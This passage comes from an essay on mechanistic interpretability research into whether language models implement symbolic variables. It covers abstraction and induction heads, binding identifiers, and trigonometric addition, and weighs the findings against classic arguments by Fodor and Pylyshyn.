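| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

A linear probe trained on one set of tokens could decode the variable from prompts with entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent for abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for induction heads. The heads' outputs therefore seem to contain a part that does not depend on the tokens, as well as a part that does.

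When the model answered wrongly, the match with variables was only slightly lower for abstraction heads (0.47, against 0.52 for right answers), but for induction heads it fell from 0.63 to 0.49. This suggests that the model may often identify the variables in the examples correctly and then fail to combine them into a prediction.

### How far two rules generalise

The word "variable" may overstate what this task can show. The first two items of an example are always different, so "variable A" and "whatever is in first place" always refer to the same item. A model could solve every problem by checking whether the third item in the completed examples repeats the first or the second, then copying the item in that position from the unfinished example.

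Yang and colleagues tested part of this with the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The parts of the induction heads that determine where they attend correlated more strongly with an item's place in the example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the variable just before it (0.33 and 0.29). Copying from a place regardless of what it contains is still a rule over a variable, and Marcus's simple network could not do it. But it is much less than the structures Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, whose parts can have parts of their own.

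The order of the stages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any transformer that solves the task has to compare items within the examples before using the result at the end of the prompt, and it has to determine which item to copy before copying it. A network that did this without abstract variables would show a similar order.

Results from twelve other models, from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, add a little evidence. With ten examples, all except the GPT-2 models were nearly perfect on the task and had significant heads of each kind. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads, which supports the idea that the abstraction stage matters. But they did have heads that qualified as symbolic induction heads. If those heads work on variables from the abstraction heads, it is unclear what they were working on in GPT-2. The test for symbolic induction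 heads may also pick out heads that respond to something simpler, such as position.

The strongest test of generality is whether the same heads do the same job in other tasks. Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on letter strings ("i j k" becomes "i j l") and on word pairs ("lazy : idle"), and again found early, middle and late stages. They then compared the scores of individual heads between the two relations in each task:

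| Kind of head | ABA and ABB | Next and previous letter | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

A value of 1 would mean that the same heads matter equally for both relations. In the word task, the induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms. A general symbol system would presumably use one mechanism and change only the relation. Here the overall plan carries over between relations, but much of the mechanism seems to be specific to each one. The letter task also needed feed-forward layers after retrieval, apparently to turn a copied letter into its neighbour in the alphabet.

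*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn and complete abstract templates if its training data consist of such templates. More surprisingly, Yang and colleagues find that similar mechanisms arise from training on ordinary text. This counts against the claim that networks need symbol processing built in. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could say that the network has learned to implement symbols. Yang and colleagues accept this reading, and add that transformers have some relevant features from the start, such as comparing tokens by similarity and separating the information a head uses to match tokens from the information it copies.

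### The same circuit with fewer examples

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The circuit was already detectable and working when the models still mostly gave wrong answers. The contribution of individual attention heads grew by up to eight times between one example and ten.

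Wessel then patched states between prompts with different numbers of examples. Patching raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent with one example in the prompt, and from 1 to 56 percent with none. The one-example result is more informative because one example is enough to identify the rule, so the model had the information but used it poorly. A prompt without examples doesn't indicate whether to follow ABA or ABB, so the patch has to supply the rule. The gain in that case shows that the later stages can apply the rule, but not that the model had inferred it.

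Function vectors gave a similar result. A function vector is the average output of certain heads over many prompts for the same task, and adding it to a new run can make the model perform that task. Yang and colleagues had found that function vectors come largely from the same heads as symbolic induction (correlation 0.86). When Wessel scaled these vectors up and added them to prompts without examples, accuracy was as high as 86 percent, but only with the retrieval stage intact, so the vectors could largely replace the induction stage but not retrieval.

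This fills a gap in the earlier evidence. Yang and colleagues' variable patches used the same tokens in both runs, so they could not show that the code for a variable works with other tokens. The probe did work with other tokens, but it only read the model's activations without changing them. An average over many random prompts keeps little information about any particular token, so if adding it still makes the model follow the rule, the model can use a code for the rule that hardly depends on the tokens.

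### How models keep track of which item belongs where

Retrieval can work only if the model has recorded that A currently stands for "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that models do this with binding identifiers, which Feng and Steinhardt described in 2023. Take the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." On their account, the model adds a label to the code for each item:

state at "Alice" = code for Alice + person label 1

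state at "Paris" = code for Paris + city label 1

The states at "Bob" and "Bangkok" carry the labels numbered 2. To say where Alice lives, the model picks the city whose label matches Alice's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the labels without changing the names or cities, and the models then tended to place Alice in Bangkok.

The model adds the labels to the items, although addition lost the roles in the example with John and the girl. Addition works here because every token has its own position, so the model never adds Alice's state to Bob's. Yang and colleagues note that the mechanism depends on such separate slots. Smolensky called such codes semi-local, because the items are distributed patterns but each place has its own units. He objected that the number of places is fixed in advance, but this matters less for a transformer, which gets a new place with every token.

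The labels can still become hard to tell apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists of pairs such as "Ann loves pie" and found that models retrieve an item partly by the position of its pair, which becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. The models combine this with two other methods. When asked who loves pie, they also look for the name whose internal representation carries information about pie, and they follow a pointer directly to "Ann". A mixture of the three methods predicted the models' answers well.

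A computer program retrieves the fortieth variable as reliably as the first, whereas labels that are hard to tell apart from their neighbours behave more like Smolensky's overloaded grid. The direct pointer is the most symbol-like of the three methods, but the models do not rely on it alone.

### Two accounts of addition

The evidence suggests that language models do not process arithmetic symbolically, even though arithmetic seems the most likely place to find symbolic processing, since children learn it as a procedure on digits.

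Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models solve simple arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units in the feed-forward layers respond to a rough pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and raise the logits of all answers that fit. For 27 + 36, one group of units might favour answers from 60 to 69, another those ending in 3, and another odd numbers. No group computes the sum, but 63 gets the highest total because it is the only answer that fits all three patterns.

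Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in three medium-sized models. They describe the code for a number as a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period T, the number a has the angle

angle = 360° × a / T

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, which is the same as rotating one by the other. For 27 + 36 this gives:

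| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 36 | Sum, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.2° | 129.6° | 226.8° | 63, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° | the last digit is 3 |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | the remainder after division by 5 is 3 |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the answer is odd |

If the model read the largest circle with an error of up to 7.2°, it could narrow the answer only to between 61 and 65. The circle with period 10 would then identify 63. The numbers 63 and 163 have the same angles on all four circles, so the part of the code that represents size has to distinguish them.

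The states contain the cosine and sine of each angle, and not the angle itself, so the model needs products of these to rotate:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For period 10, this gives (−0.309) × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.309, which is the cosine of 108°. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied during grokking adds in much the same way.

The heuristic and rotation accounts are partly compatible. One would expect a model that uses a circle with period 10 to contain a unit that responds when the result ends in 3. The accounts differ on how the model gets to that point. If it uses only heuristics, its accuracy should depend on how many of them cover a given problem, whereas rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers.

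Rotation is also harder to classify than the label "non-symbolic arithmetic" suggests. It applies one rule to two variables that can take any number, as Marcus requires. But a child adding 27 and 36 adds 7 and 6, writes 3 and carries 1, while rotation never treats the digits as separate symbols. Evidence that a model applies rules to variables is therefore not evidence that it has the structured symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn describe.

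### A mixture of codes, or rules without execution

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models combine the two approaches. Networks contain functions whose output can be graded or nearly binary, depending on the input. The sigmoid, for example, turns 0.5 into 0.62 and 1 into 0.73, but turns 6 into 0.998 and larger values into practically 1. Training can use either range. Language also calls for both kinds of processing, since "a student" requires "is", while "a group of students" allows "is" or "are", and the difference between "fast" and "swift" follows no clear rule.

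Boleda's evidence for near-discrete processing comes mostly from grammar. Bau and colleagues changed one unit in a translation model, and a French verb switched from past to present. In BERT, one attention head links words like "its" to their nouns, even when five other tokens separate them. In GPT-2, a group of heads finds the names in a text, rules out the one that appears twice and copies the other. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà found that a single circuit in Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

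These findings bear on more than one question. Boleda counts processing as near-discrete if a small part of the network plays an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. A single unit for past tense meets this definition, but it is a label without parts, like the unit for "John as lover". Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it doesn't answer their argument. The heads that copy a name are better evidence that models process structure, because they work for whichever name appears in the text. Boleda is probably right that models mix the two kinds of code, but that alone doesn't settle whether they process structure.

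Zhang is much more sceptical in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), arguing that language models can often state a correct principle but fail to apply it, as a person might explain long multiplication perfectly and still get the product wrong. Zhang attributes this to the architecture, in which the pathways for explaining a procedure are separate from those for carrying it out. In Zhang's view, models are powerful pattern-completion systems that lack the means for reliable symbolic computation.

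A model could plausibly explain multiplication correctly and still fail to do it, because textbook explanations are common in training data and writing one requires no multiplication. The architecture is a less plausible cause of the failure. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of four-digit multiplication without written steps, GPT-5.5 was almost always right and GLM-5 was wrong more than half the time. If both are transformers, as seems likely, their training and size must explain most of the difference. A single pass does have theoretical limits, but they apply to problems that need many steps in sequence, and writing out the steps removes those limits.

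Zhang and Boleda can both be right about different abilities. Nearly every sentence in the training text contains an example of subject-verb agreement, so training strongly favours a dedicated mechanism for it. The multiplication of any two particular large numbers rarely appears in text. The same model could therefore have a nearly discrete circuit for agreement and a set of patchy heuristics for multiplication.

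### Implementing symbols or approximating them

In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely approximates their three-stage process than carries it out precisely, since the heads' outputs still contain information about the tokens. In the later version, they leave the question open and note that people reason better about some contents than about others, so human symbol processing may be approximate too.

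Errors alone can't show whether a model processes symbols or only approximates them. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect errors from any physical system that processes symbols, and attribute them to the medium or to limited memory. A system that only approximates symbols can also be right nearly all the time. Researchers could distinguish the two by the pattern of errors and by what happens when they remove everything except the supposed symbols.

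For the identity rules, one could delete the token information from the abstraction heads' outputs and keep only the part from which the probe reads the variable. If the model still solved the task equally well, it would not need the token information, and it would be fair to say that it implements variables. If accuracy fell, the model would be relying on information that a true variable excludes. Wessel's results with function vectors suggest that the first outcome is possible, although 86 percent was the best case and the vectors had to be scaled up.

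Rules with nested parts would test more of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by structure. In "ks ixe, yi ptest, ks ixe", A stands for a pair of tokens instead of one. A model with real constituents should be able to treat the pair as a unit and retrieve either member. A model that only copies from a place in the example would need a separate solution for each number of tokens A could stand for. The weak overlap between heads for different word relations makes this kind of reuse doubtful, but the identity rules tested so far are too simple to determine whether it occurs.

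Measuring how binding errors grow with the number of items helps distinguish exact pointers from overlapping labels. Exact pointers should fail at a constant rate, or only when the list exceeds some limit. With overlapping labels, errors should become more frequent as the list gets longer, and the model should mostly retrieve a neighbouring item by mistake. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues fit overlapping labels, at least for retrieval by position, and are the clearest evidence so far that models approximate.

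The same wrong answer can have different causes. A model that adds digit by digit and drops the carry in 27 + 36 writes 53. A model that adds angles might also write 53, by getting the last digit right and misreading the larger circle. But a dropped carry always makes the result too low, and it can happen only in sums that have a carry. An error in rotation could just as well give 73, and could turn 21 + 32, which has no carry, into 43 or 63. Counting errors of exactly ten in sums with and without a carry would therefore help to distinguish the two methods, even in models whose internal states are not public.
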